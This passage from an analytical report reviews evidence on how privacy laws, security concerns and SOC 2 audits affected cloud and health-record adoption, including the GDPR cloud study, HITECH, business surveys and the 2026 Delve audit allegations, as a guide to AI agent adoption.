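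Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used billing records from one of the largest cloud providers to compare firms that used data centers only in Europe with firms that used them only in the United States. The data storage comparison covered about 16,000 firms on each side. Firms were compared within the same industry and with similar earlier cloud use, and the two groups had followed similar trends before the law. In the first year after it took effect, European firms stored 13 percent less data than they would have if they had followed the American trend. In the second year they stored 26 percent less and did 15 percent less computing. The study measures these gaps in logarithms, which slightly overstate falls of this size; the exact second-year figures are about 23 and 14 percent. European firms' storage may have grown more slowly,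 without firms deleting anything.

Demirer and colleagues then estimated how much more expensive data would have to become for firms to behave this way. Their model assumes that firms need data and computing together, and treats the GDPR as a hidden surcharge on data. The surcharge averages 22 percent in the version revised in February 2026. It was around 20 percent in the 2024 version, according to NBER's *Firm Responses to the EU's Data Privacy Requirements* (2024). Firms' total production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent, depending on the industry, because data is a small part of their spending. A rule can therefore considerably reduce the use of a technology while adding little to the cost of doing business. The surcharge estimate depends on the model, whereas the falls in storage and computing come directly from usage records.

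Manufacturers cut storage most, by 40 percent, compared with 25 percent for software firms and 18 percent for other service firms, even though manufacturers have the smallest surcharge in the model. One explanation in the paper is that manufacturers had less sophisticated data systems and complied by using less data. Companies with little in-house expertise could respond to requirements for AI agents in the same way, by giving agents less to do instead of building the controls that would let them do more.

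The study measures depth of use among existing customers. Its sample includes only firms that had used the provider continuously for a full year, beginning two years before the law took effect, so it leaves out any company that postponed its first move to the cloud because of the GDPR. Official EU figures on how many firms buy cloud services measure adoption instead. Among firms already in the cloud, European ones became less likely to leave than American ones, so counting customers would have missed the decline in use.

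The study also covers only one cloud provider, so some of the decline could reflect firms moving data to a competitor or to their own machines. This probably explains little of it, because the results were similar for firms that used no other cloud provider and for start-ups, which seldom own servers. The sample excludes multinationals, which had the most scope to shift data between continents. Some of the decline may also be what legislators wanted, if firms stopped collecting personal data they had no good reason to hold. Computing fell too, which suggests that firms gave up more than unused data, but the study does not estimate the benefits of privacy.

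### Privacy rules that came with money

Other research on American hospitals found that a privacy rule can accompany greater use of a technology. A health information exchange lets otherwise unconnected hospitals and clinics share patients' records. Miller and Tucker's account implies that privacy laws should badly hurt these exchanges, since sharing is their whole purpose. *The Impact of Privacy Regulation and Technology Incentives* (Adjerid, Acquisti and colleagues, 2016) tested this by comparing states that funded or otherwise encouraged exchanges, states that regulated the privacy of shared records, and states that did both.

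The data showed whether each local health care market had an exchange planned or running in every half-year from 2004 to 2009. Privacy rules alone were associated with fewer exchanges, in line with Miller and Tucker, and incentives alone brought no measurable gain. *Privacy Regulation Can Improve Technology Adoption in Health Care*, a Carnegie Mellon University article (Simmons, 2016), reports that only states that combined incentives with a patient consent requirement saw a net increase in working exchanges, of 11 percent. Exchanges in those states also reported less trouble over privacy.

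The results are compatible if a consent rule both reassures patients and costs money. The cost outweighs the reassurance unless the exchange has funding, in which case it can afford to ask for consent, and fewer patients and doctors object. This resembles Akerlof's argument that a credible guarantee can keep a market from failing, except that here someone else paid for the guarantee. It's also possible that states which passed both kinds of law were more serious about making exchanges work, and so had better-run projects. Only 25 states and the District of Columbia had any such law by 2016, so the evidence for each combination comes from a fairly small number of states.

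The type of privacy rule matters too. Miller describes her later work with Tucker on genetic tests for cancer risk, which used surveys of more than 80,000 people. Testing was more common under rules that gave patients control over who could see their results. It was less common under rules that required clinics to warn patients about privacy risks, largely because fewer hospitals offered the tests. State and federal bans on genetic discrimination had no detectable effect.

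In another study, they looked at states that excused hospitals from reporting a data breach if the lost data was encrypted. More hospitals then adopted encryption, as the states had intended, but reported data losses rose because encryption did not prevent fraud by staff or the loss of equipment. A rule that favors one control can spread that control without making anyone safer, and customers who insist on a particular certificate run the same risk.

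### The federal subsidy

In 2009 Congress passed the HITECH Act, which paid hospitals about $21 billion to adopt electronic records and added new data-security rules. Adler-Milstein and Jha compared 4,268 hospitals that were eligible for the money with 851 that were not, according to Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*. The University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) gives the yearly increases in adoption.

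| Average yearly rise in the share with electronic records | Before the payments | After they began | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible hospitals | 3.2 points | 14.2 points | +11.0 |
| Ineligible hospitals | 0.1 points | 3.3 points | +3.2 |

Subtracting one change from the other gives 7.8 percentage points a year, which matches the 8 that AJMC's *HITECH Act resulted in significant gains in EHR adoption in hospitals* reports as the subsidy's effect. The parallel-trends assumption is debatable here because the program paid acute-care hospitals, so the comparison group was other kinds of hospital, almost none of which had been adopting EHRs before the program.

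*Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals* (Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2014) found a smaller effect. The study covered independent hospitals and counted a hospital as an adopter if it had at least one of two advanced functions, according to The Incidental Economist's *What did the HITECH Act do?* Adoption rose from 48 percent in 2008 to 77 percent in 2011. The study estimated that without the subsidy, adoption would have been 67 percent in 2011 and would have reached 77 percent by 2013, two years later than it did. Each extra adoption cost $48 million, because most of the money went to hospitals that would have adopted anyway.

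These figures make it unlikely that privacy laws had limited electronic records to a small share of hospitals. Adoption was rising quickly, and Dranove and colleagues estimate that it would have kept rising without the subsidy. Getting hospitals to exchange records was harder. The program at first required only that systems be able to exchange data, and Miller reports that this wasn't enough because hospitals and software vendors had financial reasons to block exchange. Sharing records easily also makes it easier for a hospital's patients to go elsewhere. Congress prohibited such blocking in a 2016 law. The lack of sharing was therefore partly a commercial decision, though it could have been mistaken for an effect of privacy law.

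### What carries over to audits and AI agents

The percentages in these studies are a poor guide to the effect of a customer's audit demand. A state privacy law made every exchange of records harder for as long as it was in force, and a discovery rule exposed a hospital to a new risk with every patient. A software vendor, however, can show the same audit report to hundreds of customers, so the cost per sale falls as the vendor grows, and the report doesn't limit what the product can do. This suggests that audit demands reduce adoption less than these privacy and discovery rules did, at least for large vendors, but none of the studies measured audit demands.

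Discovery rules deterred mainly small hospitals, and Demirer and colleagues found that the GDPR raised the cost of data more for small firms than for large ones. Some of the work of preparing for an audit is also nearly the same for small companies as for large ones. Forecasts for AI agents should therefore allow for larger effects on small vendors and customers than on the big companies that surveys tend to reach.

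Miller and Tucker's network result suggests looking at which permissions a requirement removes. The invoice agent is most valuable if it can query suppliers' systems and instruct the bank. A reviewer who approves the agent but forbids it to share data outside the company removes much of that value and gives suppliers less reason to install their own agents. If agents come to deal mostly with other companies' agents, such restrictions could slow adoption well beyond the companies that impose them.

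The discovery study may be the closest parallel to AI agents. An agent that pays invoices can log every document it read and every action it took, and security reviewers will usually want it to. In a lawsuit over a misdirected payment, the supplier's lawyers will want the same log. A company could therefore satisfy its auditors and still hold off on using the agent because its lawyers worry about the evidence the log creates. A faster security review would not speed adoption in that case.

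## What companies said held them back from the cloud

None of these natural experiments tested what happened when a customer demanded security evidence from a cloud provider. Surveys about what held companies back from using the cloud come closer to that question. Only 4 percent of firms named security in one survey, but 74 percent of respondents did in another.

### Official surveys and trade polls

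The lowest figures come from the US government's Annual Business Survey, which went to about 300,000 employers in 2019 and covered 2016 to 2018. According to *Factors adversely affecting adoption and utilization of cloud computing services*, a table from the government's science-statistics center (NCSES), 4.14 percent of firms said concerns about safety and security had adversely affected their use of the cloud, and only 0.96 percent named laws and regulations. Cost was the most common obstacle, at 6.92 percent. More than half of firms (54.26 percent) said nothing had held them back, and 30.39 percent said the cloud did not apply to their business.

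European firms reported far more concern. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, surveyed enterprises with at least ten staff in early 2014 and found that 19 percent used cloud services. Interoperable Europe's *Security risks limits growth of cloud services* (2014), a European Commission news item, reported that 39 percent of these users named the risk of a security breach as a limit on further use. Non-users most often named insufficient knowledge of the cloud (42 percent), followed by the risk of a breach (37 percent), according to Eurostat's *Cloud computing services used by one out of every five enterprises* (2014).

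National figures from the same year are similar. In Statistics Finland's *One-half of enterprises use cloud services* (2014), 42 percent of non-users named a lack of information or expertise, 28 percent security risks and uncertainty about where their data would be, 26 percent cost, and 23 percent legal uncertainty. In Statistics Netherlands' *Three in ten companies use paid cloud services*, about four in ten non-users named security risks, and about as many named insufficient knowledge.

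Polls by technology companies produced the highest figures. ITPro's *Cloud security remains concern for corporates* reports a poll of 163 IT staff by Network Instruments, which sells network-monitoring tools. In that poll, 74 percent named the security of corporate data and 33 percent named compliance. SiliconANGLE's *Security, compliance the biggest barriers to cloud adoption* (2016) reports a poll of 1,080 people by Evolve IP, a cloud provider, in which 55 percent named security, 40.5 percent compliance and 38 percent privacy. The article calls security their "biggest barrier", but the percentages add up to more than 100, so respondents must have been able to choose more than one answer.

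| Who answered | Named security | Named law or compliance |
|---|---|---|
| US firms of all sizes (NCSES) | 4% | 1% |
| Finnish non-users (Statistics Finland) | 28% | 23% |
| EU non-users (Eurostat) | 37% | not given |
| EU cloud users (Interoperable Europe) | 39% | not given |
| Dutch non-users (Statistics Netherlands) | about 40% | about 33% |
| Evolve IP's respondents (SiliconANGLE) | 55% | 40.5% |
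| Network Instruments' respondents (ITPro) | 74% | 33% |

A third company, CipherCloud, asked about events instead of opinions. According to CU Times, two-thirds of the 50 IT professionals it polled at Dreamforce, a conference run by the cloud software company Salesforce, said that concerns about security, privacy, data location or compliance had stopped or delayed at least one cloud project. This is closer to what a forecaster needs, but a company with a single two-week delay across forty projects would count the same as one that had abandoned the cloud. A random sample of 50 would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, and this sample was not random because everyone in it was attending the conference. CipherCloud also had a commercial interest in the result, since it sells encryption for cloud data.

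### Why the figures differ so much

Part of the gap comes from which firms are counted. Excluding firms that called the cloud irrelevant raises the share that named security in the American survey from 4 to about 6 percent. Among the roughly 15 percent of all firms that named a specific obstacle, about 27 percent named security. That is close to the Finnish figure, which is instead a share of all non-users, including any who had no complaint.

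The American survey also covers much smaller firms than Eurostat's, which left out those with fewer than ten employees. More than three-quarters of the firms the American survey represents have fewer than ten employees, and 95 percent have fewer than 50, according to slides by Acemoglu, Buffington and colleagues (2021), *Technology and the Size and Composition of Workforce in U.S. Firms*. A café with four employees may have little data worth stealing, and it has no security team to object to a cloud service.

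The format of the question also affects the answers. The American form listed ten possible answers for each of five technologies, so a busy respondent could just tick "no factors". In Phaphoom, Wang and colleagues' *A survey study on major technical barriers* (2015), respondents instead rated a statement about each of six obstacles. Sixty percent agreed that security was a barrier, and 90 percent agreed that constant availability was important to their decision. Few people will deny that availability matters when asked directly. Adopters and non-adopters rated it almost equally, so these ratings don't help explain who adopted.

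The American survey's list of obstacles left out slow internet connections, which *Digitalization, Cloud Computing, and Innovation in U.S. Businesses* estimates could have held back about 5 percent of businesses. That share would have put slow connections ahead of security.

Respondents also tend to name the problems they deal with at work. Financial analysts often completed the American survey for their companies, and they would know what a cloud contract cost but might not know how long a security review had taken. The trade polls mostly reached IT staff, who would know about the review. In a KPMG survey of 650 senior executives whose companies used the cloud, summarized by Phaphoom and colleagues, 33 percent named the cost of implementation and 30 percent named data loss and privacy.

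Sponsors had an interest in some of the results. In Network Instruments' poll, the second most common concern was being unable to monitor end users' experience, a problem the company's products address. Phaphoom and colleagues reviewed eleven industry surveys from 2011 to 2013 and found that consultancies and IT service companies had commissioned most of them. Nearly all the surveys only counted how often respondents named each obstacle. But sponsorship is unlikely to explain the whole difference between trade polls and official statistics. Evolve IP had little to gain from making the cloud look dangerous, yet more than half of its respondents named security.

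### Users and non-users

Some obstacles keep companies out of the cloud, and companies meet others while using it. D'Este, Iammarino and colleagues, in *What hampers innovation?*, call the first kind "deterring" barriers and the second "revealed" barriers, which firms discover by trying to innovate. A firm that reports a revealed barrier has already adopted the technology, though the barrier may limit how much the firm uses it. The same distinction applies to surveys about AI agents.

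*Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports American firms' answers separately for cloud users and non-users. Security was named as an obstacle by 7 percent of users and 3 percent of non-users, and laws and regulations by 2 percent of users and almost no non-users. Part of this difference arises because 44 percent of non-users said the cloud did not apply to them. Among the remaining firms, roughly 7 or 8 percent of users and 5 or 6 percent of non-users named security. Cost does not show the same pattern, since 6 percent of users and 7 percent of non-users named it.

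These results suggest that security concerns did more to limit how much U.S. firms used the cloud than to keep them from adopting it. The European results are less clear. In Europe, 39 percent of users named the risk of a breach as a limit on further use, and 37 percent of non-users named it as a reason for staying out. Because four-fifths of firms were non-users, about 30 percent of all European firms named security as a reason for staying out, and about 7 percent as a limit on further use.

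The 30 percent figure overstates how many firms stayed out of the cloud because of security alone, since a firm could name insufficient knowledge as well. Such answers are also only weakly related to adoption. In Finland, 51 percent of firms used the cloud, compared with 19 percent in the EU as a whole, but 42 percent of non-users in both blamed a lack of knowledge.

Non-users in technically skilled industries are more informative, because they probably know what they are turning down. Eurostat reported that security was the leading obstacle for non-users in information and communication, and in professional and scientific services, followed by uncertainty about the law and the location of data. In Evolve IP's poll of IT professionals, 70 percent of respondents with no cloud services also named security. So security probably kept some well-informed firms out. But these two industries also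 used the cloud more than any others, at 45 and 27 percent, so the concern can't have been decisive for most of their firms.

### The claim of a 26-fold effect

Phaphoom and colleagues went further than most survey researchers and tested whether people with greater security concerns were more likely to work for companies that had not adopted the cloud. They reported that the "likelihood" of non-adoption increased by up to 26 times. That figure is an odds ratio comparing people who strongly agreed that security was a barrier with people who strongly disagreed.

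Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 10 percent of those who strongly disagreed worked for non-adopters, their odds of working for one would be 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 26.4 gives about 2.9 to 1, or a 75 percent chance. Non-adoption would then be 7.5 times as likely, even though its odds would be 26.4 times as high.

The estimate is also very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.7 to 410, probably because very few people strongly disagreed. People who were neutral had odds 14.9 times as high as those of people who strongly disagreed, so going from neutral to strong agreement multiplied the odds by only about 1.8.

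A more serious problem is that the wording of the security statement makes it partly a measure of adoption, the outcome it is supposed to predict. Respondents rated the statement that sharing data security information with a cloud vendor "is a barrier to my organization adopting cloud computing". Someone whose company had not adopted could easily agree, but someone whose company had adopted would be calling something a barrier even though it had not stopped them. For the other five obstacles, respondents rated whether something was important or affected the decision, which adopters could agree with as readily as non-adopters. This may partly explain why security stood out.

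The 352 respondents were volunteers recruited through LinkedIn, Twitter, Facebook and cloud forums in April and May 2011. About 57 percent said their organization had decided to adopt the cloud, three times the share Eurostat found among European firms in 2014. A model based on security concerns, integration concerns, industry and region correctly classified 70 percent of respondents as adopters or non-adopters, compared with 57 percent for simply guessing that everyone had adopted.

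Other studies that Phaphoom and colleagues reviewed found smaller effects or none. In a study of 101 small and medium-sized firms, the only significant factor was the decision-maker's knowledge of the cloud. Another study, with 349 responses from Germany, found that expected benefits influenced decisions much more than perceived risks did, although security was the largest of those risks.

### Large firms worried more and adopted more

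In the Eurostat survey, 57 percent of large enterprises named the risk of a security breach, compared with 38 percent of small and medium-sized ones, according to *Cloud security remains a barrier for CIOs across Europe* (Saran, 2014). Large enterprises were also twice as likely (24 percent against 12 percent) to use the public cloud, where customers share a provider's machines. Despite their concern, the share of large enterprises using any kind of cloud service later rose by 21 percentage points in four years, to 56 percent, according to Eurostat's *Cloud computing services used by more than one out of four enterprises* (2018). Among all enterprises, it rose by 7 points, to 26 percent.

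Large firms were nearer the steep part of the S-curve, where gains in percentage points are biggest. But if both groups follow a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, the speed *r* was about 0.21 a year for large enterprises and 0.10 for all enterprises, so the firms that worried most were still adopting about twice as fast. The surveys can't rule out that these firms would have adopted even faster without the worry.

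The concern did limit the kind of work that firms moved to the cloud. Phaphoom and colleagues cite research on financial institutions that considered projects with personal or confidential data ineligible for the cloud. A bank with such a policy could rent servers for its public website but keep its customer accounts in its own data center.

Surveys that count every firm equally give such a bank little weight. Suppose an economy has 99 firms with 10 workers each and one bank with 1,000. If only the bank says security held it back, the survey result will be 1 percent, although the bank employs about half of all workers and probably does more than half of the computing. In the American survey, cloud users were 34 percent of firms but employed 61.8 percent of workers. Many large, complex firms also answered "don't know" or left the technology questions blank, according to slides by Acemoglu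 and colleagues. The 4 percent figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of the share of American businesses that felt held back by security, but a poor guide to how much computing stayed out of the cloud because of it.

The surveys suggest that security concerns rose with firm size and, at least among large firms, limited how extensively they used the cloud more than whether they adopted it. The surveys don't measure how much work firms kept out of the cloud, or how much of the concern came from customers' and regulators' demands for evidence. Some of that evidence may have helped adoption, as Akerlof's argument implies, and Phaphoom and colleagues advised cloud providers to get certified to respected security standards to attract new customers.

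## How SOC 2 reports work, what they cost and how they spread

In the United States, a cloud provider usually answers customers' security concerns with a SOC 2 report, which it can reuse for every customer. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, could not let each customer audit its systems without considerable disruption (Schoenfeld 2020, *Are Financial Statement Audits Too Coarse?*), so it pays the accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) to examine them and write reports for its business customers.

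### From scope to opinion

The vendor's managers first decide which service the examination will cover and which of five "trust services" categories it will include. Security means keeping intruders out, and availability means keeping the service running. Processing integrity means handling data completely and correctly. Confidentiality covers business secrets and other restricted information, while privacy covers personal data. *Why Your Customers Ask for a SOC 2 Report* (2026), a guide from the accounting firm EisnerAmper, calls security the only mandatory category. Vendors add the others mainly because customers ask for them in contracts and questionnaires.

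The managers then describe the system, including the people and procedures behind the software, and list the controls that meet the published criteria for each category. The criteria set aims, and each vendor chooses how to meet them. To control access, for example, one vendor might close a departing employee's accounts within a day, while another might review all accounts every month. The managers must also sign a statement that the description is fair and the controls are suitably designed, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011), which introduced SOC 2 to accountants.

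Next, the auditor tests the controls. For the vendor that closes accounts within a day, the auditor might pick 25 people who left during the year and look up when their accounts closed. If two accounts stayed open for a week, the report lists this, and customers can decide whether it matters. Asking the vendor's staff whether they close accounts on time would provide much weaker evidence. *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, a February 2026 article in the Journal of Accountancy, warns that rushed examinations may rely too heavily on such answers.

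Finally, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the description is fair and whether the controls gave reasonable assurance that the vendor met its service commitments and system requirements (*Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, 2022). The vendor sets these commitments itself, so if it promises to restore service within two days, the auditor tests it against that deadline, even if some customers need the service back in two hours.

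The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) created SOC 2. Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, says in the Journal of Accountancy article *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that a SOC 2 report provides the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. But neither is a guarantee, and Schoenfeld notes that audit firms typically are not liable for a data breach at a company they have examined.

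A report with a favorable opinion can also leave out much of what a customer depends on. A vendor may exclude its suppliers' controls from the examination, so a company that sells an invoice agent but rents the servers and AI model behind it could present a report that covers only its own software. None of the SOC 2 criteria are specific to AI. Many reports also list controls that customers must operate themselves, such as limiting who can change the agent's payment threshold. Mondaq's *The evolution of SOC reporting* describes a 2024 benchmark study in which 81.9 percent of reports listed between 0 and 20 of these customer controls.

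### How soon a new vendor can have a report

A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to 12 months. SOC 2 had no generally accepted minimum period when it began, according to Journal of Accountancy. Drata, which sells software for preparing for these audits, says that large buyers most often ask for Type II and that the observation period is around six to 12 months (Turner, *SOC 2 Becoming an Early Priority for B2B Companies*).

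To illustrate how much the choice of report matters, suppose a new vendor starts preparing on January 1 and has all its controls running by April 1, and its auditor needs six weeks after the period ends to finish testing and write the report. The preparation and writing times are made up.

| Report | Period covered | Earliest date | Time from start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | April 1 only | Mid-May | 4½ months |
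| Type II, three months | April to June | Mid-August | 7½ months |
| Type II, six months | April to September | Mid-November | 10½ months |
| Type II, twelve months | April to March | Mid-May of the next year | 16½ months |

Better software can shorten the preparation and the report writing, but not the observation period. If AI tools cut preparation to two weeks and the auditor's final work to one, a Type II report with a six-month observation period would still take almost seven months. A start-up that can build an agent in a few weeks may therefore have a product months before it has the report its largest prospective customers want.

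The vendor may not lose all of that time. According to Drata, buyers increasingly accept a credible timeline for getting a report. The vendor could also show buyers a Type I report, or start the observation period while it is still finishing the product. A vendor that starts preparing only when a large customer asks will probably face most of the delay.

Drata found that its smaller customers completed the process more often than its larger ones, which have more systems and departments to cover. But Drata's customers pay for audit software, so they probably take audits more seriously than most start-ups, and Drata warns against treating its data as a census.

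### From SAS 70 to SOC 2

Buyers wanted evidence of vendors' security before a suitable report existed. *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox*, by the security executive Zeltser, recounts the history. In 1992 the AICPA issued SAS 70, a standard for examining outside firms whose work could affect their customers' financial statements, such as payroll processors. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, public companies needed evidence that their vendors' controls worked, and SAS 70 reports became the usual evidence.

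Buyers then began asking for the same reports as proof of security, and vendors advertised themselves as "SAS 70 certified", although no such certification existed. SAS 70 had no required list of controls, so a vendor with good locks and poor passwords could ask the auditor to check only the locks. The research firm Gartner called the misuse "deceptive and harmful".

In 2010 the AICPA issued a replacement for SAS 70 that covered financial controls, and in 2011 it introduced SOC 2 for the other categories. Schellman's *SOC 2 Guidance Observations and Attestation Update* (2011), an audit firm's post from that May, describes the SOC 2 guide as newly released. The current criteria date from April 2017, according to AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, and Confidentiality*. In 2022 the AICPA revised the "points of focus", which suggest what to consider under each criterion,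 but did not change the criteria, as Colby (2023) explains in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*. Even so, EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) warned vendors that they might have to change their controls and disclosures.

Companies were already buying cloud services when SOC 2 appeared. The 2011 article in the Journal of Accountancy that introduced it listed cloud providers among the firms to which companies were outsourcing work. SAS 70 reports may have reassured some of these early customers.

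Demand for the reports seems to have grown as businesses moved to the cloud. Bourke (2016), an accountant, wrote in *Explaining the 3 faces of SOC* that interest was higher than at any time since the launch five years earlier, because businesses were rapidly moving their data to cloud providers. A simple comparison over time would therefore show cloud use and SOC 2 reports rising together, whether the reports had sped up cloud adoption, slowed it or had no effect.

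AICPA's *SOC survey results point to the value of SOC 1 and 2* (2023) summarizes a survey of more than 400 firms. It links an increase in demand of almost 50 percent to growing awareness of security at outside suppliers. The figure is hard to use because the summary gives no period for the increase. Growth of 50 percent would be about 22 percent a year over two years but 8 percent a year over five.

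SOC 2 spread partly because vendors whose customers demanded a report then demanded one from their own suppliers. In Sacra's *SOC 2 Procurement Chain Reaction*, Shrav Mehta, who runs the audit-software company Secureframe, says that a company with a SOC 2 report starts to think all its sensitive suppliers need one too, and that the demand eventually reaches start-ups with 10 or 20 employees. According to Zeltser, software from companies such as Drata and Vanta made the audits affordable for such small firms. About 70 percent of Drata's customers now have SOC 2, but many of them presumably bought the software to get it.

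### What the audits cost

The best evidence on large companies comes from Schoenfeld's *Cyber Risk and Voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) Audits*, which used hand-collected audit reports. It found that about 29 percent of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, received SOC audits. Most of them managed data for other companies as part of their business. The audit of Amazon Web Services (AWS) covered 92 controls, including some on encrypted data transfers and software development.

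In one study, companies with SOC audits paid about $900,000 a year, or 70 percent, more in audit-related fees than companies without them. At an assumed rate of $300 an hour, that would buy 3,000 hours of an accounting firm's time. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid $6.2 million for its SOC audits in 2018. The audits may not account for the whole $900,000 difference. The comparison allows for industry and other differences between companies, but those that get SOC audits may also have more complicated systems and buy more of other audit-related services. The figure is also not the price of a single SOC 2 report, because the study includes SOC audits of financial controls and one company can have several reports.

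A start-up pays far less. One customer of Delve, an audit-software company, was first quoted $15,000 for SOC 2 and eventually paid $6,000 for a package that also included several other services. Neither figure includes the time employees spend writing policies and collecting evidence.

Schoenfeld argues that companies pay for these audits only if the benefits exceed the costs, so the audits must be worth at least their fees. This is reasonable for the company that pays, but that company's main benefit may be keeping customers who would otherwise leave. A vendor would pay $900,000 to keep $5 million in sales even if the report gave customers no useful information. The fees therefore don't show whether the audits help buyers or only cost vendors money.

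### A toll on new vendors or a shared review

SOC 2 could slow adoption because new vendors must spend money and months getting a report before large customers will buy from them. It could also speed adoption by replacing hundreds of separate reviews with one.

Sharing an audit report saves work when a vendor has many customers and they use the report in place of most of their own review. Suppose a vendor has 300 customers, and each full security review takes 60 hours of the customer's and vendor's time combined, or 18,000 hours in total. If the vendor instead buys an audit that takes 3,000 hours, and each customer needs only 10 hours to read the report and ask a few questions, the total falls to 6,000 hours. But if customers read the report and still do most of their usual review, at 55 hours each, the total rises to 19,500. For a start-up with three customers, even 10-hour reviews would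 save only 150 hours, which might be less than a small audit takes.

The report seems to replace only part of the customer's review. *A Control-Driven Framework for Secure SaaS Onboarding in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) proposes a process in which, before anyone signs a contract, the vendor still fills in a questionnaire on matters such as security, privacy, insurance and finances, and reviewers also read its SOC 2 report. According to eSecurity Planet's *SOC 2 Compliance Is Reshaping Enterprise Procurement*, vendors without a report can still win large customers but may face longer reviews and more questionnaires. *SOC Audit Using Third Party Assurance Together* (2026), from Forvis Mazars, another accounting firm, mentions that customers send extra questionnaires when a report is late. These accounts suggest that the report saves some work, but two of them come from an article and an accounting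 firm describing common practice, and none measures the hours saved.

Suppliers' experiences also differ. In *No Silver Bullet* (2025), an interview study of small Danish companies that sell to other businesses, one participant said customers are happy once a supplier can present its compliance documents and findings. Another, whose company serves airports around the world, said certifications were not absolute guarantees because laws differ between countries.

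For an established vendor with many customers, the shared-report reading is more convincing. New vendors probably lose some sales or wait several months for them. This slows the spread of a technology much less than it slows the new vendors, because their potential customers can often buy something similar from a company that already has a report. The delay matters most when only new vendors offer the product, which was more likely in the first years of AI agents than it is now that large software companies sell them too.

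No published study appears to have measured how SOC 2 affects buyers' adoption. Schoenfeld studied which companies get audits and what they pay, and Phaphoom and colleagues did not test their advice that providers should show customers their security controls. To measure the effect, a researcher would need to know when each vendor received its first report and how its sales changed, compared with similar vendors that had none. This would be hard, partly because vendors may share SOC 2 reports only with readers who know enough about the system, and the US securities regulator does not collect them.

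### Reports produced in a hurry

Time pressure also affects the quality of reports. Dozens of companies now sell software for SOC 2 audits, and some promise results within weeks or even hours, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The software can save work by pulling evidence directly from a vendor's systems. But these companies also send customers to accounting firms, which may feel pressure to work quickly and cheaply. Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, says that with some firms "you can compare any five of their reports" and find that only the client's logo has changed.

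In March 2026, an anonymous writer who worked for one of Delve's customers accused the start-up of faking compliance. The post, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), alleged that the company's software came with ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never happened and a standard list of ten risks that customers could accept unchanged. Delve had promised customers about 10 hours of work instead of hundreds. Its $6,000 package supposedly included SOC 2, an ISO 27001 certificate and a 200-hour test in which specialists try to break into the customer's systems. Even if the full price had gone to the test, that would have been $30 an hour.

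A leaked spreadsheet led to the reports of hundreds of Delve's customers. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports contained nearly identical text, including the same grammatical errors, and all 259 Type II reports had the same auditor conclusions, word for word.

Delve denied the allegations. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company said that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, and that its ready-made documents are templates for customers to edit. It also said that overlapping language is to be expected when many companies use the same set of controls.

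The identical wording is weaker evidence than it looks, because auditors often use standard language for their opinions, and a shared mistake shows only that the reports came from the same template. IANS reports the whistleblower's more serious allegations that someone wrote audit conclusions before the observation periods had ended and marked controls as effective without evidence of access reviews or incident tests. If these are true, those Type II reports do not show that the controls worked over the period. The auditors' working papers should show when they did the tests and what they examined.

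The start-up investor Y Combinator cut ties with Delve in April while the allegations were still in dispute, according to Villpress' *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims* (2026). Inc.'s *The Delve scandal* reports that several customers announced moves to rival platforms. They apparently still needed SOC 2 reports. Researchers may also be able to measure what a credible report is worth by comparing the later sales of Delve's customers with those of similar companies that used other platforms.

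The AICPA had already begun to respond to the wider problem in April 2026, when it published ethics guidance for auditors who work with these software companies. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* lists arrangements that can threaten an auditor's independence, such as a software company setting the audit's deadline or fee, or supplying a large share of the auditor's clients.

In May the AICPA sent an alert to peer reviewers, the accountants who check other accounting firms' work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. A reviewer who sees warning signs such as unreasonably short timelines may select several files, often about five, from different partners and compare them with one another and with earlier reports. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the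 reviewer will probably conclude that the audits did not meet professional standards. The firm may then have to change how it manages quality or have outsiders review its finished work. From June 1, AICPA staff also planned to contact review teams before those teams examined firms that do SOC 2 work.

It is unclear whether this will change much. Zeltser knows of no firm that has been disciplined for lax SOC 2 examinations, and the vendor still chooses the auditor and the scope. Pawlicki says most vendors hire credible firms, though her institute has an interest in saying so.

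Customers could catch some poor reports by reading them, but according to eSecurity Planet, many ask only whether a vendor "has SOC 2" and never request the report. A vendor can satisfy such a customer quickly and cheaply, so the requirement hardly slows adoption, but it gives the customer little assurance. Stricter peer reviews would make the reports more informative, and probably slower and more expensive for vendors that had relied on shortcuts. If buyers stop trusting the reports, they may go back to doing their own full reviews, which would take even longer.

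## Cloud adoption set against the dates of regulator guidance

Regulators' guidance on the cloud has known dates, so cloud adoption can be compared before and after it. Customers' demands for audit reports spread too gradually for such a comparison. If banks and hospitals were waiting for regulators to explain how existing rules applied, their cloud use should have been low before the guidance and grown faster afterwards.

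### Guidance arrived six to eleven years after the launch

The table counts calendar years from 2006, when Amazon launched its cloud services. The EU figures are the share of enterprises with at least ten staff that paid for any cloud service.

| Year | Years since 2006 | Cloud adoption | Guidance or law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 6 | – | US bank examiners' statement (July) |
| 2014 | 8 | EU 17.8% | – |
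| 2016 | 10 | EU 19% | UK guidance for financial firms (July); US health privacy guidance (October) |
| 2017 | 11 | US 78.4% of firms with any IT function | European Banking Authority's recommendations (December) |
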